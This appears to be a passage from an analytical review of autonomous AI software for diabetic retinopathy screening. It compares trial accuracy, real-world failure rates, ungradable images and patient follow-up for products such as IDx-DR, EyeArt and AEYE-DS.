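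The FDA based its decision on a smaller part of the same trial. According to the summary in Innolitics' *EyeArt*, the analysis excluded 122 people from the retina clinics, 96 people with a recorded history of retinopathy, 24 who were too young, and others who did not meet the criteria or complete the protocol. That left 655 people who resembled the patients EyeArt was meant for. The summary's four subgroups add up to 168 of 178 diseased eyes flagged (94.4%) and 922 of 1,068 other eyes cleared (86.3%). Both percentages are slightly lower than the published ones, as one might expect with the specialist-clinic patients removed.

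EyeArt performed about as well in primary care alone, flagging 103 of 110 diseased eyes and clearing 526 of the 609 others. But nearly all of these results come from the period when the clinics could seek out higher-risk patients. Before that, the primary care sites had enrolled only 45 people, with 11 diseased eyes among them. Across all sites, EyeArt flagged 38 of 41 eyes with vision-threatening disease. That is a good result, but the margin of uncertainty is wide because there were so few such eyes.

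AEYE-DS, from AEYE Health, can work with a single photograph of each eye, centred on the fovea. Its first trial ran at seven sites in the United States and one in Israel. According to the summary in Innolitics' *AEYE-DS*, the researchers enrolled 531 people, again used novice operators, and compared the software with a reading centre that had wide stereo photographs and OCT scans. The researchers did not need enrichment. AEYE-DS flagged 53 of 57 people with more-than-mild disease (93.0%) and cleared 370 of 405 without it (91.4%). These accuracy figures cover 462 people and leave out 13% of those enrolled. The software gave a result for 99.1% of the people it could be scored on.

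The researchers also tested AEYE-DS with two photographs per eye. It detected one more person with the disease, which raised sensitivity to 94.7%, but specificity fell to 88.6%. A second photograph covers more of the retina, so the software has more chances to find disease and to raise a false alarm. The lower end of the interval for specificity was 85.2%, below the study's goal of 87%, so this version missed one of its two goals. The FDA cleared the device for use with one or two photographs per eye. In its summary, the company calls the lower specificity acceptable because the software would not miss people with the disease, although it had missed three of the 57.

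In April 2024, the FDA cleared AEYE-DS for use with the Optomed Aurora, a handheld camera that is smaller than a tabletop model. The FDA (2024) summary describes two American studies, again with novice operators and no enrichment. In the first, with 317 people, sensitivity was 92% and specificity 94%. In the second, with 362 people, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 89%, but sensitivity fell to 90% when the reference standard included OCT. About 99% of people in each study got a result, and roughly 90% did not need dilating drops. In the second study, results were better in people under 55.

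Moving to a handheld camera did not obviously reduce accuracy, but the studies could easily have missed a moderate loss. At a prevalence of about 12%, each included only around 40 people with the disease, and the confidence intervals for sensitivity start at 79% and 80%. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, which reported all three AEYE-DS studies in August 2026, describes them as exceeding their performance goals. If the handheld studies had the same 82% sensitivity goal as the tabletop study, their estimates exceeded it but the lower ends of their intervals did not.

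### Devices authorised in 2025 and 2026

The FDA cleared no new device of this type in 2025 and one in 2026, according to the related clearances listed on the device-database page *K240058*. It cleared the 2026 device, iPredict-DR from the New York company iHealthScreen, on 2 July for use with the DRSPlus camera.

Its trial enrolled 922 people, and the main analysis covered 871. The software flagged 184 of the 215 people with more-than-mild disease (85.6%) and cleared 602 of the 656 others (91.8%), according to the FDA (2026) summary. The same Wisconsin reading centre provided the reference standard. According to the summary, operators may train themselves in half an hour or less, compared with four hours of training in the IDx-DR trial. The new product entered the market eight years after the first authorisation with about the same measured accuracy as IDx-DR, so the standard for authorisation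 does not seem to have risen much.

AEYE-DS may also be cleared for use with another tabletop camera, Topcon's newer NW500. AEYE Health and Topcon announced that the combination had 92% sensitivity and 90% specificity and produced a result for every patient, according to Eyewire's *AEYE Health partners with Topcon Healthcare announce results of autonomous DR screening*. These are company figures, and the companies were still seeking clearance when they announced them.

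### Can the figures be ranked?

Side by side, the results look like a league table.

| System | Counted by | Share with disease | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Person | 24% | 87.4% | 89.5% |
| EyeArt (FDA analysis) | Eye | 14% | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| AEYE-DS, tabletop, one photograph per eye | Person | 12% | 93.0% | 91.4% |
| AEYE-DS, handheld, first study | Person | 12% | 92% | 94% |
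| AEYE-DS, handheld, second study | Person | 12% | 93% | 89% |
| iPredict-DR | Person | 25% | 85.6% | 91.8% |

These results don't show that EyeArt finds more disease than IDx-DR, because EyeArt's figures count eyes, whereas a clinic refers people. Suppose the software clears 86.3% of healthy eyes. It would clear both eyes in 74.5% of healthy people if false alarms in a person's two eyes were unrelated, and in 86.3% if they always came in pairs, so the true figure lies somewhere between. Sensitivity tends to be higher per person than per eye, because someone with disease in both eyes needs only one of them flagged.

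A program's measured sensitivity also depends on how severe the cases in the trial are. Almost all the cases IDx-DR missed were at the lowest severity that counted as a case. A program that caught every advanced case and 80% of the mild ones would have a sensitivity of 90% in a trial where half the cases were mild, and 95% in a trial where a quarter were. Enrichment, the choice of clinics and the exclusion of patients with known retinopathy all change the mix of severity, and they differed from trial to trial.

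The trials' reference standards also differed. IDx-DR's graders decided by a majority of three, while EyeArt's trial used two graders and called in a third when they disagreed significantly. EyeArt's graders judged macular oedema from photographs alone. When reference images were unusable, the IDx-DR analysis left those patients out, but the iPredict-DR analysis counted them as diseased, so each one the software cleared counted as a missed case. This could have lowered iPredict-DR's sensitivity even if the software detected disease just as well. According to the iPredict-DR summary, eight of the 871 people had images too poor for a result, yet its counts of right and wrong answers add up to all 871, so the analysis must have assigned those eight a result somehow.

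Even if the trials had been identical, one system's higher sensitivity might only reflect a lower threshold for flagging disease. EyeArt flagged a larger share of diseased eyes than IDx-DR did of diseased people, but it also raised more false alarms, and IDx-DR's maker could have got a similar effect by lowering its threshold. AEYE-DS had both higher sensitivity and higher specificity than IDx-DR, which a different threshold alone cannot explain. But its tabletop trial had only 57 diseased people, and its interval for sensitivity, 83.3% to 97.2%, includes nearly all of IDx-DR's interval.

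A fair ranking would require testing every system on the same patients, graded in the same way, as the London comparison of eight European systems did. This is harder for the American products because the FDA has authorised each one only with particular cameras. Patients would have to sit for several sets of photographs, and the result would rank combinations of camera and software rather than software alone.

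## How does autonomous eye screening perform in routine clinics?

Almost everyone in the American trials got a result, partly because staff could retake poor photographs and widen the pupils with drops. Many routine clinics don't use drops, and in some of them more than a third of patients get no result.

### Patients who get no result

In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital where eye doctors hold a clinic only once a week. Staff used no eye drops and could not retake photographs after submitting them. They failed to get a full set of photographs from 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%). The remaining 555 patients (63.4%) received a result.

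The ban on retakes and drops probably explains much of the shortfall. In the IDx-DR pivotal trial, 64.7% of participants succeeded with their first set of photographs, close to the German figure, and most of the others succeeded after retakes or drops. The match may be partly coincidence, because the German patients were in hospital and half had type 1 diabetes.

Small pupils were a major cause of failure. Among the 141 patients whose pupils Hunfeld and colleagues measured, only 32% of those with a pupil under 3 mm got a result. Cataract, a clouding of the lens, also blocks the view. The software rejected the photographs of 11 of the 18 patients whose records noted a cataract obscuring the right retina. Both problems become more common with age, and patients with a result were 46 on average, compared with 61 for those whose photographs the software rejected. The researchers looked at each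 factor separately, so they can't say how much age matters apart from pupils and cataract.

The operator's skill mattered too. One nurse failed to get a full set of photographs from 15.8% of 474 patients and another from 3.3% of 212. A medical student got full sets from all 86 patients, but the software rejected 46.9% of them on the first day. By the fourth day it rejected none, and after a break of 196 days it rejected 18.8%. The numbers are small but suggest that staff who screen only occasionally may lose the skill between patients.

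Pupil-dilating drops make many more eye photographs readable. In *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders*, a study of 700 people photographed with a handheld camera, human graders could not read the images of at least one eye in 31.0% of people before drops and 11.4% afterwards. Clinics avoid drops partly because they can trigger acute glaucoma, a sudden and dangerous rise in eye pressure, although this is rare. Hunfeld and colleagues cite a Rotterdam study in which it happened to two of 6,760 people. Some clinics also lack staff who are allowed to give drops or have time to monitor patients afterwards.

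### What happens to them next

Referring everyone without a result can send many extra patients to specialists. *AI-Human Hybrid Workflow Enhances Teleophthalmology for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Dow, Khan and colleagues, 2023) reports on 12 months of IDx-DR use at seven clinics affiliated with Stanford University. The clinics used no pupil-dilating drops, but patients sat in the dark for two minutes before being photographed, and staff could repeat the photographs up to four times. Even so, 446 of 1,222 encounters (36.5%) produced no result. About 147 more were positive, so nearly half of all encounters required a referral, most of them because the photographs had failed. The patients who saw a specialist waited a median of 53 days.

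Many of these referrals were avoidable. IDx-DR rejects the whole set of four photographs if one is inadequate, but a retina specialist could read 88.1% of the rejected sets. A stricter consensus of specialists reviewed about half of the rejected sets and accepted 77.7% of those. With more staff training, the share of encounters that produced a result rose from 63.5% to over 70% in the second year.

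Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, show how much disease patients who get no screening result can have. They studied 1,716 patients at the same German hospital, over a longer period that includes the one Hunfeld and colleagues covered. An ophthalmologist examined every patient's eyes with the pupils dilated. The published percentages correspond to these counts.

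| IDx-DR's result | More-than-mild disease | No disease or mild disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected | 165 | 164 | 329 |
| Not detected | 18 | 798 | 816 |
| No result | 130 | 441 | 571 |
| Total | 313 | 1,403 | 1,716 |

Among patients with a result, sensitivity was 90.2%, slightly higher than in the pivotal trial. It falls to 52.7% if everyone without a result counts as missed. How many people with the disease would see a specialist depends on whether the hospital refers those without a result. If all 571 people without a result saw a specialist, 295 of the 313 people with the disease (94.2%) would be seen. The hospital would then have to refer 900 patients in all, and the software would spare slightly under half of all patients screened a specialist's examination. If none of the 571 saw a specialist, only 165 people with the disease would be seen.

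Patients who couldn't be photographed at all were at particularly high risk. The paper's figures for RetCAD, a second program that scores even poor photographs, imply that 46 of these 98 patients (47%) had more-than-mild disease, compared with 18% of all patients. Advanced eye disease may itself make photography harder, or it may be more common in patients with small pupils and cloudy lenses. Either way, a clinic should refer these patients promptly and not just ask them to come back next year.

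Studies often exclude people without a result when calculating accuracy. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites a review of research in poorer countries in which about 31 studies excluded them.

### Software that accepts photographs it should reject

A low rate of ungradable results is reassuring only if the accepted photographs are good enough to read. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested the program RetinaLyze in ten Danish general practices, without pupil-dilating drops. The program accepted every image, although two people experienced in judging image quality considered 18.6% of them ungradable. It detected retinopathy in 14 of 19 affected eyes, and two of the five it missed had ungradable images.

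*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* found the same problem at a community health centre in India. The software graded 99.5% of 686 eyes, including nearly all of the 50 whose photographs human graders could not read. Twenty-one of those 50 eyes had cataracts. When software accepts an unreadable photograph, the patient may get a false all-clear instead of the referral that would follow a rejection. Clinics choosing between products should therefore ask how often each one accepts photographs that people can't read, as well as how often it fails to give a result.

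### Accuracy at Stanford and Lausanne

For 18 months before the Stanford clinics introduced IDx-DR, retina specialists read the clinics' photographs remotely and found more-than-mild disease in 5.6% of the encounters they could grade. With the same cameras and mostly the same staff, IDx-DR reported it in 19.0%.

Dow and colleagues checked IDx-DR's results and specialists' rereadings of the photographs against in-person examinations by retina specialists. IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 60.3%. The rereadings had a sensitivity of 69.5% and a specificity of 96.9%, in an overlapping but larger group of patients. It seems the software produced many more false alarms and the specialists rereading the photographs missed more disease.

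The software's sensitivity and specificity need correcting, though, because they come from only 80 of the 776 encounters with a result. Judging from the percentages, specialists examined 44 of about 147 patients the software had flagged, but only 36 of about 629 it had cleared. Examining a larger share of flagged patients makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. If the unexamined patients in each group had disease at the same rate as the examined ones, sensitivity would be about 80% and specificity about 89%, much closer to the pivotal trial's results. These estimates are very rough because they depend on a single missed case among the 36 cleared patients who were examined.

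Dow and colleagues also calculated that if a specialist had reread every positive result before referral, false alarms among the 80 would have fallen from 23 to one, with no loss of sensitivity. That may be optimistic, because a human check can also reject correct results. In five other comparisons they describe, the specialists' consensus was negative although both the software and the in-person examination had found disease.

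*Accuracy of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Real-Life Clinical Practice* (Riotto, Gasser and colleagues, 2024) covers 1,350 patients screened with IDx-DR at an eye hospital in Lausanne. The researchers excluded 209 patients (15.5%) because the software rejected their photographs. The software reported no retinopathy in 795 of the rest, and two retina specialists agreed in every case. The researchers conclude that clinicians can fully trust a negative result.

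The Lausanne patients were too healthy to support that conclusion. All of them had already had a full eye examination that found no retinopathy, and the hospital had sent people at high risk elsewhere. Only four patients had moderate disease, and none had severe disease. The software flagged all four, but that result is statistically compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 40%. The evidence that it can detect whether a patient has any retinopathy is better, since it flagged all 127 patients with at least mild disease.

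The European version of IDx-DR grades disease as absent, mild, moderate or severe, and in Lausanne it often graded too high. It graded 102 patients as moderate or severe, but the specialists agreed that only four of them had more than mild disease. Specificity at that level was still about 91%, but so few patients had more than mild disease that nearly all the positives were false.

Dow and colleagues list other studies of IDx-DR, with sensitivities ranging from 65% in Germany to 100% in Spain. The studies used different reference standards and different rules on eye drops, so it is hard to tell how much of the variation is due to the software.

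### Many systems, the same photographs

Running several programs on the same photographs removes most of those differences. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven programs on 311,604 images from 23,724 US veterans, photographed in Seattle and Atlanta. *The Path to Validating AI Screening Systems*, by Lu, Rajesh and colleagues, reports that sensitivity ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Most of the programs did no better than the human graders, and one detected only 74.4% of proliferative disease.

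These results were of limited use to buyers because the researchers did not say which program produced which results. The University of Washington's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* identifies Eyenuk, the maker of EyeArt, as one of the five participating companies, but nobody outside the study can tell how EyeArt scored.

The London comparison did name the products. For *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (2025), Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues invited 25 companies, and eight agreed to take part. The maker of IDx-DR was invited but was not among the eight. They ran the eight companies' programs on 201,438 screening encounters from 2021 and 2022. Every patient had received drops, and the reference standard was the screening programme's final human grade.

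England refers people with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with maculopathy (signs of disease at the centre of the retina). The American threshold differs because the lowest level classed as more than mild in the United States is classed as mild in England.

| System | Sensitivity, referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative disease | False positives among people with no retinopathy | Share of all encounters flagged |
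|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

All eight programs detected at least 95.8% of proliferative disease. Human first graders detected about the same share, but the comparison slightly favours the graders because nobody rechecks most of the photographs they call normal. The programs differed much more on mild retinopathy with maculopathy, which made up about three-quarters of referable cases. Human graders disagree most about mild disease, so some of the apparent misses may be errors in the reference standard.

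As in the American trials, different thresholds explain only part of the difference in performance between products. NEC detected slightly more disease than EyeArt but flagged far more healthy people, while EyeArt detected more disease than EyeCheckup with about half the false positives. With so many patients, even small differences in sensitivity change how many cases are missed. Among 1,978 encounters with proliferative disease, EyeArt missed about 12 and MONA about 63.

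Poschkamp and colleagues lowered RetCAD's threshold for referral, which raised its sensitivity from 70.4% to 93.6% and cut its specificity from 93.9% to 69.1%. They chose and tested the new threshold on the same patients, so it would probably perform worse on new ones.

Unreadable photographs were also a problem in London. Rudnicka and colleagues counted a photograph as positive if the software rejected it, because a person would then have to look at it. Based on their totals, human graders had marked about 5,600 encounters as ungradable. EyeArt cleared about 4% of these, but MONA cleared nearly two-thirds, which makes MONA's low false positive rate look less impressive.

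### Did the systems work equally well for everyone?

The London patients were 39% South Asian, 32% White and 17% Black. The researchers chose a sample large enough to compare these groups on proliferative disease. For moderate-to-severe and proliferative retinopathy, each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups, although the gap reached seven points for older patients.

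Results varied more between ethnic groups when milder referable disease was included. DRISTi detected 91.0% of referable disease in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, and Retmarker had a similar gap. For EyeArt and NEC, the difference was less than one percentage point. Among people without referable disease, EyeArt wrongly flagged a higher share of Black patients than White patients (48.1% versus 35.8%), while DRISTi flagged a lower share (37.8% versus 54.4%). Rudnicka and colleagues describe performance as equitable, which is fair for the most dangerous disease but too generous for some products when milder disease is included.

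Age made a larger difference. MONA's sensitivity for referable disease was 90.2% in people under 30 and 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Human graders also do worse with older patients. In a separate check covering two London programmes, the first human grader correctly referred 99.4% of active proliferative disease in the youngest group and 91.7% in the oldest. Cataracts and small pupils probably explain both declines.

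### Why English researchers want software to read first

Rudnicka and colleagues recommend that software read the photographs before human graders do and report normal results autonomously. In England, a first grader currently reads every set of photographs, and a more senior grader rereads all those with any retinopathy and a tenth of those without. The software would take over the first grader's job.

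False positives cause much less trouble when people read the encounters that the software flags. EyeArt flagged 97,671 of the London encounters, and about a quarter of those had referable disease. Referring all of them to hospital would overwhelm the eye clinics, but using EyeArt as a first pass would roughly halve the number of encounters that people have to read. England requires its human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. Only Remidio meets both requirements at the thresholds in the table, so most of these products would be poor at making referrals alone, though several could help a team of graders.

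The expected savings are modest for a national service. An estimate based on earlier software put them at £8–10 million a year for about two million people, or £4–5 per person. Singapore already uses a program called SELENA+ nationally in a similar way, and economic modelling put the reduction in screening costs there at 20%, according to Retinal Physician. In Scotland, researchers tested a newer program on 11 years of past screening and estimated that people would need to grade only about 44% of episodes. The London comparison also used past photographs, so it can't show how a first pass would work in a live service.

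American primary care clinics usually have no graders to pass a positive result to, so software that needs a human grader would not help them. This is the main argument for letting the American devices act alone. The United States also has no national screening programme, and fewer than two-thirds of adults with diabetes follow the advice on eye screening. Without graders, the devices need higher specificity, because every false alarm and every failed photograph can use up a specialist's appointment. Clinics with access to remote readers, like those at Stanford, can choose the English design instead.

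The first-pass design gives little protection to a patient whom the software wrongly clears, because in both countries usually no person will look at that patient's photographs. In England, the patient's main protection is the programme around the software, which routinely uses eye drops to make poor photographs less likely and invites people back every year, or every two years if their risk is low. An American patient with the same false result depends on the clinic, or on remembering to book the next test.

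## Should the benchmark be an expert's accuracy or the patients who go unexamined?

People who disagree about how accurate autonomous software must be often have different patients in mind. Some are thinking of patients whose eye photographs a trained grader would otherwise have read, while others are thinking of patients who would have had no eye examination that year.

One position is that software must be at least as accurate as the reader it replaces, because otherwise some patients lose a diagnosis they would have received. The other is that it should be compared with the care patients actually get. Abràmoff and colleagues took the second position when they published the IDx-DR trial, noting that fewer than half of patients with diabetes have eye examinations as often as recommended and that large campaigns had not raised the figure in 15 years. On this view, a test that detects 87%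 of cases among people nobody would otherwise examine is a gain, even if a better test exists elsewhere.

Abràmoff and colleagues also wrote that ophthalmologists who look into the eye directly detect only 33%, 34% or 73% of the disease, depending on the study. This claim would satisfy those who hold the first position.

### How much disease do specialists find?

Those three figures come from papers published in 1993, 2002 and 2004. In each case, ophthalmologists examined patients' retinas through a lens (indirect ophthalmoscopy), and the researchers compared the results with a formal grading of retinal photographs.

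The 34% comes from *The sensitivity and specificity of single-field nonmydriatic monochromatic digital fundus photography* (Lin, Blumenkranz and colleagues, 2002), a study of 197 people with diabetes. Each person had an ophthalmologist's examination with dilated pupils, a single photograph without dilation, and a set of seven stereoscopic colour photographs that served as the reference standard. The threshold for referral was ETDRS level 35, as in the IDx-DR trial. The ophthalmologists found 34% of the people who needed referral and raised no false alarms. Readers of the single photograph found 78%, with a specificity of 86%.

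The ophthalmologists' misses were mainly early retinopathy. A few tiny bulges in the vessels are easy to overlook in a living eye, and a grader can study a photograph for much longer. The perfect specificity also suggests that the doctors reported only disease they were sure of. If they had flagged every doubtful case, they would have found more disease and raised some false alarms. So the 34% is good evidence that ophthalmoscopy is a poor way to find early disease, but weak evidence of how often a specialist overlooks disease that threatens sight.

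The 73%, which comes from a study of video imaging systems, also needs careful interpretation. It is more than twice the other two figures, so the result clearly depends on the doctors, the patients or the method. *Imaging Modalities Employed in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reports the same sensitivity, 73%, for optometrists using a slit lamp (a microscope for examining the eye). But the reference standard in that comparison was another slit-lamp examination, which would tend to miss the same early changes.

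None of the three older studies tested IDx-DR, so comparing its 87% with their figures means comparing different patients from different decades. Even so, IDx-DR is probably better than ophthalmoscopy at finding early retinopathy. In a later paper on a trial in Bangladesh, Abràmoff and others go further and describe the software as much more accurate than human specialists. Three old studies of one technique are not enough to support that claim.

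Trained graders who read retinal photographs do much better than doctors using ophthalmoscopy. In the London comparison, graders doing the first reading correctly identified 96.4% of active proliferative disease, according to Retinal Physician. Software that is more accurate than a doctor using ophthalmoscopy may still be less accurate than a trained grader reading a good photograph.

### How many people go unexamined?

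Estimates of attendance at diabetic eye screening vary enough to support very different conclusions. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* cites average screening rates of 66.9% in high-income countries and 39.3% elsewhere. *Patient acceptance of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care* reports that 36% of people with type 2 diabetes in Denmark missed their recommended interval in 2023, and that an earlier registry study found no recorded screening in six years for 26.6%. England's national programme reached 82.7% in 2017–18. The case for autonomous AI on grounds of access is therefore much weaker in England than in a poor American city, where the rate may be 30–40%.

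Examining patients during a visit they are already making can almost eliminate missed examinations, at least in a trial. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) describes the ACCESS trial, which randomly assigned 164 people aged 8 to 21 to two groups. One group had an IDx-DR examination on the spot, and the other received a referral to an eye specialist and a scripted explanation of why it mattered. All 81 people in the software group completed an examination, compared with 18 of 82 (22%) in the referral group within six months.

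The 100% figure is partly a result of the study's design. The patients had just agreed to join a study of eye screening when staff took the photographs at the same visit, and some already knew the device from earlier research. They were also under 22, the minimum age in the device's US authorisation, and young eyes are easy to photograph without drops.

In routine use with adults, the gain was far smaller. *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity* (Huang, Channa and colleagues, 2024) compared testing at Johns Hopkins primary care sites in 2019 and 2021, covering more than 17,000 patients in each year. The share of patients tested rose from 46.1% to 54.5% at sites that introduced IDx-DR between those years, and stayed at about 40% at the other sites. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the sites with the software gained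 7.6 percentage points more than the others (95% confidence interval 5.2 to 10.1).

Johns Hopkins did not choose the sites at random, and the pandemic fell between the two years, so part of the gain may reflect a faster recovery at some clinics. Even with the software, about 45% of patients went untested. Some of the groups with the worst access benefited most. Testing rose from 45.5% to 57.4% among Black patients and from 30.2% to 43.8% among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes. Testing hardly changed among Asian patients or those who preferred a language other than English.

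A second Johns Hopkins study, published in March 2026, has attracted stronger claims than its design supports. *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) covered 3,745 adults seen at the university's eye institute. Doctors had referred 3,352 of them and the software 393, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026). African Americans made up 64.9% of the patients referred by the software and 44.4% of those referred by doctors.

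That study included only patients who had attended, so it can't show what share of referred patients turn up. The sites with the software also already served a higher share of Black patients (47.5% in 2021, against 32.5% at the other sites, according to Huang and colleagues). That difference alone would produce much of the gap, even if the software changed nobody's behaviour. An association remained after statistical adjustment, but Leong and colleagues call their analysis exploratory and urge caution in reading it. Abràmoff, who still has a stake in the software's maker, co-wrote this study, the earlier Johns Hopkins study and ACCESS.

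### From a positive result to an appointment

A positive result helps a patient only if a specialist then sees them. In ACCESS, 25 people tested positive and 16 of them (64%) saw an eye specialist within six months. Wolf and colleagues compare this with the 22% of the referral group who attended. But the people who tested positive had just heard that they had eye disease, while the referral group had only heard that they should book a check, so some difference was likely whether AI or a clinician did the testing.

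The number of specialist visits was almost the same in both groups, 16 in the software group and 18 in the referral group. None of the 18 people in the referral group had the disease. A retina specialist reviewed the software group's photographs and put the software's sensitivity at 100% and its specificity at 78.9%, which implies that ten of the 25 people it flagged had the disease and 15 were false alarms. Disease was therefore much more common among the patients the software referred, though most of them were healthy. The paper does not report how many of the ten attended.

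In a survey, 82.5% of the software group, or about 66 people, agreed that their eyes were healthy. Only 56 had tested negative, so at least ten must have agreed despite hearing that they had tested positive.

The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda isolated the effect of immediate results on whether patients attended their referral. Software screened 827 people and marked 275 for referral, according to *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*. Half of the 275 received the result at once, and the others received it three to five days later, after a human had graded the photographs. Attendance was 51.5% in the first group and 39.6% in the second. The effect is plausible but statistically fragile, because with one fewer attender in the first group the difference would not have been significant at the usual 5% level.

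A 2025 meta-analysis, *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake*, rates RAIDERS at high risk of bias because 60.4% of participants dropped out. That is exactly the share of the delayed group who did not attend, so the meta-analysis seems to have counted the trial's outcome as missing data.

The same meta-analysis reports that software screening raised the odds of attending a follow-up appointment by 89%. This figure is hard to interpret because the analysis combined attendance at follow-up with attendance at screening. The Johns Hopkins study by Huang and colleagues, which measured only whether people had been tested, supplied 17,590 of the 20,108 patients. When the researchers pooled only the four studies of hospital attendance, the odds ratio was 4.04, with a wide interval from 1.87 to 8.71.

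In *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways*, Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues (2026) examined only attendance after referral. They found that attendance was 23.9 percentage points higher with software across six studies, but they rate the certainty of this estimate as low. The gain was 37 to 42 points in the two studies that compared software with referring every patient with diabetes without any test, and 12 to 24 points in the four that compared it with human grading of photographs. Some of the studies also gave patients other help. Staff at a St Louis clinic, for example, phoned patients to arrange the appointment, and a Thai programme sent text reminders.

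A Tanzanian trial should give a more useful answer, because it counts only attendance by people who really have referable disease. The trial, described in *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*, assigns 2,364 people either to software with immediate counselling or to human grading with a phone call, typically two to four weeks later.

### Where the advantage disappears

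Suppose 1,000 people have diabetes and 200 of them have retinopathy that needs a specialist. If half of the 1,000 attend a specialist who detects 73% of disease, the specialist finds 73 cases. If the software screens all 1,000 with 87% sensitivity, it flags 174 of the 200. The software finds more than twice as many cases, but the benefit may not be twice as large, because those 174 people still have to make an appointment with a specialist, while the 73 are already in a specialist's care.

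The two approaches are equal when 42% of the flagged patients attend, because 73 is 42% of 174. If 64% attended, as in ACCESS, 111 people with disease would reach a specialist, and if 51.5% attended, as in RAIDERS, 90 would. At the rate in the Stanford clinics, where 35.5% attended within 90 days, 62 would, which is fewer than under the old system. The Stanford figure probably understates attendance, because it counts only appointments at the university's own eye institute.

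More generally, the software matches the existing system when attendance after a positive result is (a × h) / (c × s). Here a is the share of patients who already see a specialist, h is the specialist's sensitivity, c is the share who get a result from the software, and s is the software's sensitivity. The table gives this break-even attendance, assuming that everyone gets a result (c = 1).

| Share already seeing a specialist | Specialist detects 34% | Specialist detects 73% | Specialist detects 95% |
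|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10% | 21% | 27% |
| 50% | 20% | 42% | 55% |
| 75% | 29% | 63% | 82% |
| 90% | 35% | 76% | 98% |

With the old 34% figure for ophthalmoscopy, software comes out ahead almost anywhere, but it hardly can if specialists find nearly everything and most patients already attend. The result also depends on how many patients get a result from the software. At the German hospital where 63.4% did, break-even attendance in the original example would rise from 42% to 66% if nobody referred the rest.

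The example is also slightly inconsistent, because it assumes that the specialist misses 27% of disease in people who come for a first exam but none in people the software has flagged. If the specialist misses 27% in both groups, the break-even attendance rises to 57%. A doctor who knows that a patient has tested positive would probably look harder, so the break-even attendance should lie between 42% and 57%.

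The calculation leaves out a large advantage of the software, which is that specialists see far fewer people for each case they find. Under the old system, they see 500 people to find 73 cases. With 90% specificity, the software refers 254 people, 174 with disease and 80 without. If half attend, specialists see 127 people, 87 of whom have the disease. A clinic with too few specialists might reasonably choose the software even when it finds no more disease overall.

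### Tuberculosis: software in place of a missing radiologist

Tuberculosis screening in poorer countries raises the same question, because a mobile unit can X-ray hundreds of people a day in places with no radiologist to read the images. In 2021 the World Health Organization issued a conditional recommendation that software may replace human readers of digital chest X-rays when programmes screen people aged 15 or over for tuberculosis. It rated the supporting evidence as low certainty.

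The shortage of human readers made the software attractive, but the WHO also based its decision on accuracy. Its reviewers compared three commercial products with human readers and judged their accuracy to be broadly similar, so the software met the stricter test of matching the reader it replaced.

The software gives each X-ray a score. People above a chosen threshold go on to a laboratory test, usually of sputum, and people below it normally get no further test, so the software's result is final for them. A false alarm leads to a laboratory test rather than a specialist's appointment. The WHO left programmes to choose their own thresholds using local data, because the same score can mean different things in different populations. Scars from old tuberculosis, for example, can look like active disease.

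A programme with limited money may do better with a less sensitive threshold. In a hypothetical population of 10,000 people, 100 have tuberculosis.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% | 80% |
| Specificity | 70% | 90% |
| People with tuberculosis flagged | 90 | 80 |
| False alarms | 2,970 | 990 |
| Laboratory tests needed | 3,060 | 1,070 |

If the programme can afford 1,070 tests, 80 people with tuberculosis would get a laboratory test at the higher threshold. At the lower threshold, the money would run out after testing about a third of the people flagged, including only about 31 with the disease. Requiring the most sensitive setting would therefore mean finding fewer cases.

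### Objections to the access argument

The access argument is a good reason to put cameras in ordinary clinics, but a human could still read the photographs. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge that remote reading has improved screening rates over the past two decades. They considered using it as the comparison for ACCESS but chose specialist referral, partly because that is the standard of care and because the quality of remote reading varies between networks. The trial therefore measured the combined effect of an on-site camera and autonomous software, and the camera may account for most of that effect.

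The software adds an answer before the patient leaves. The best estimate of this benefit is the 12-point difference in RAIDERS. Leigh and colleagues note that a human grader could also give a result on the spot, although few programmes arrange this. The comparison with remote reading is irrelevant where nobody can find or pay for graders.

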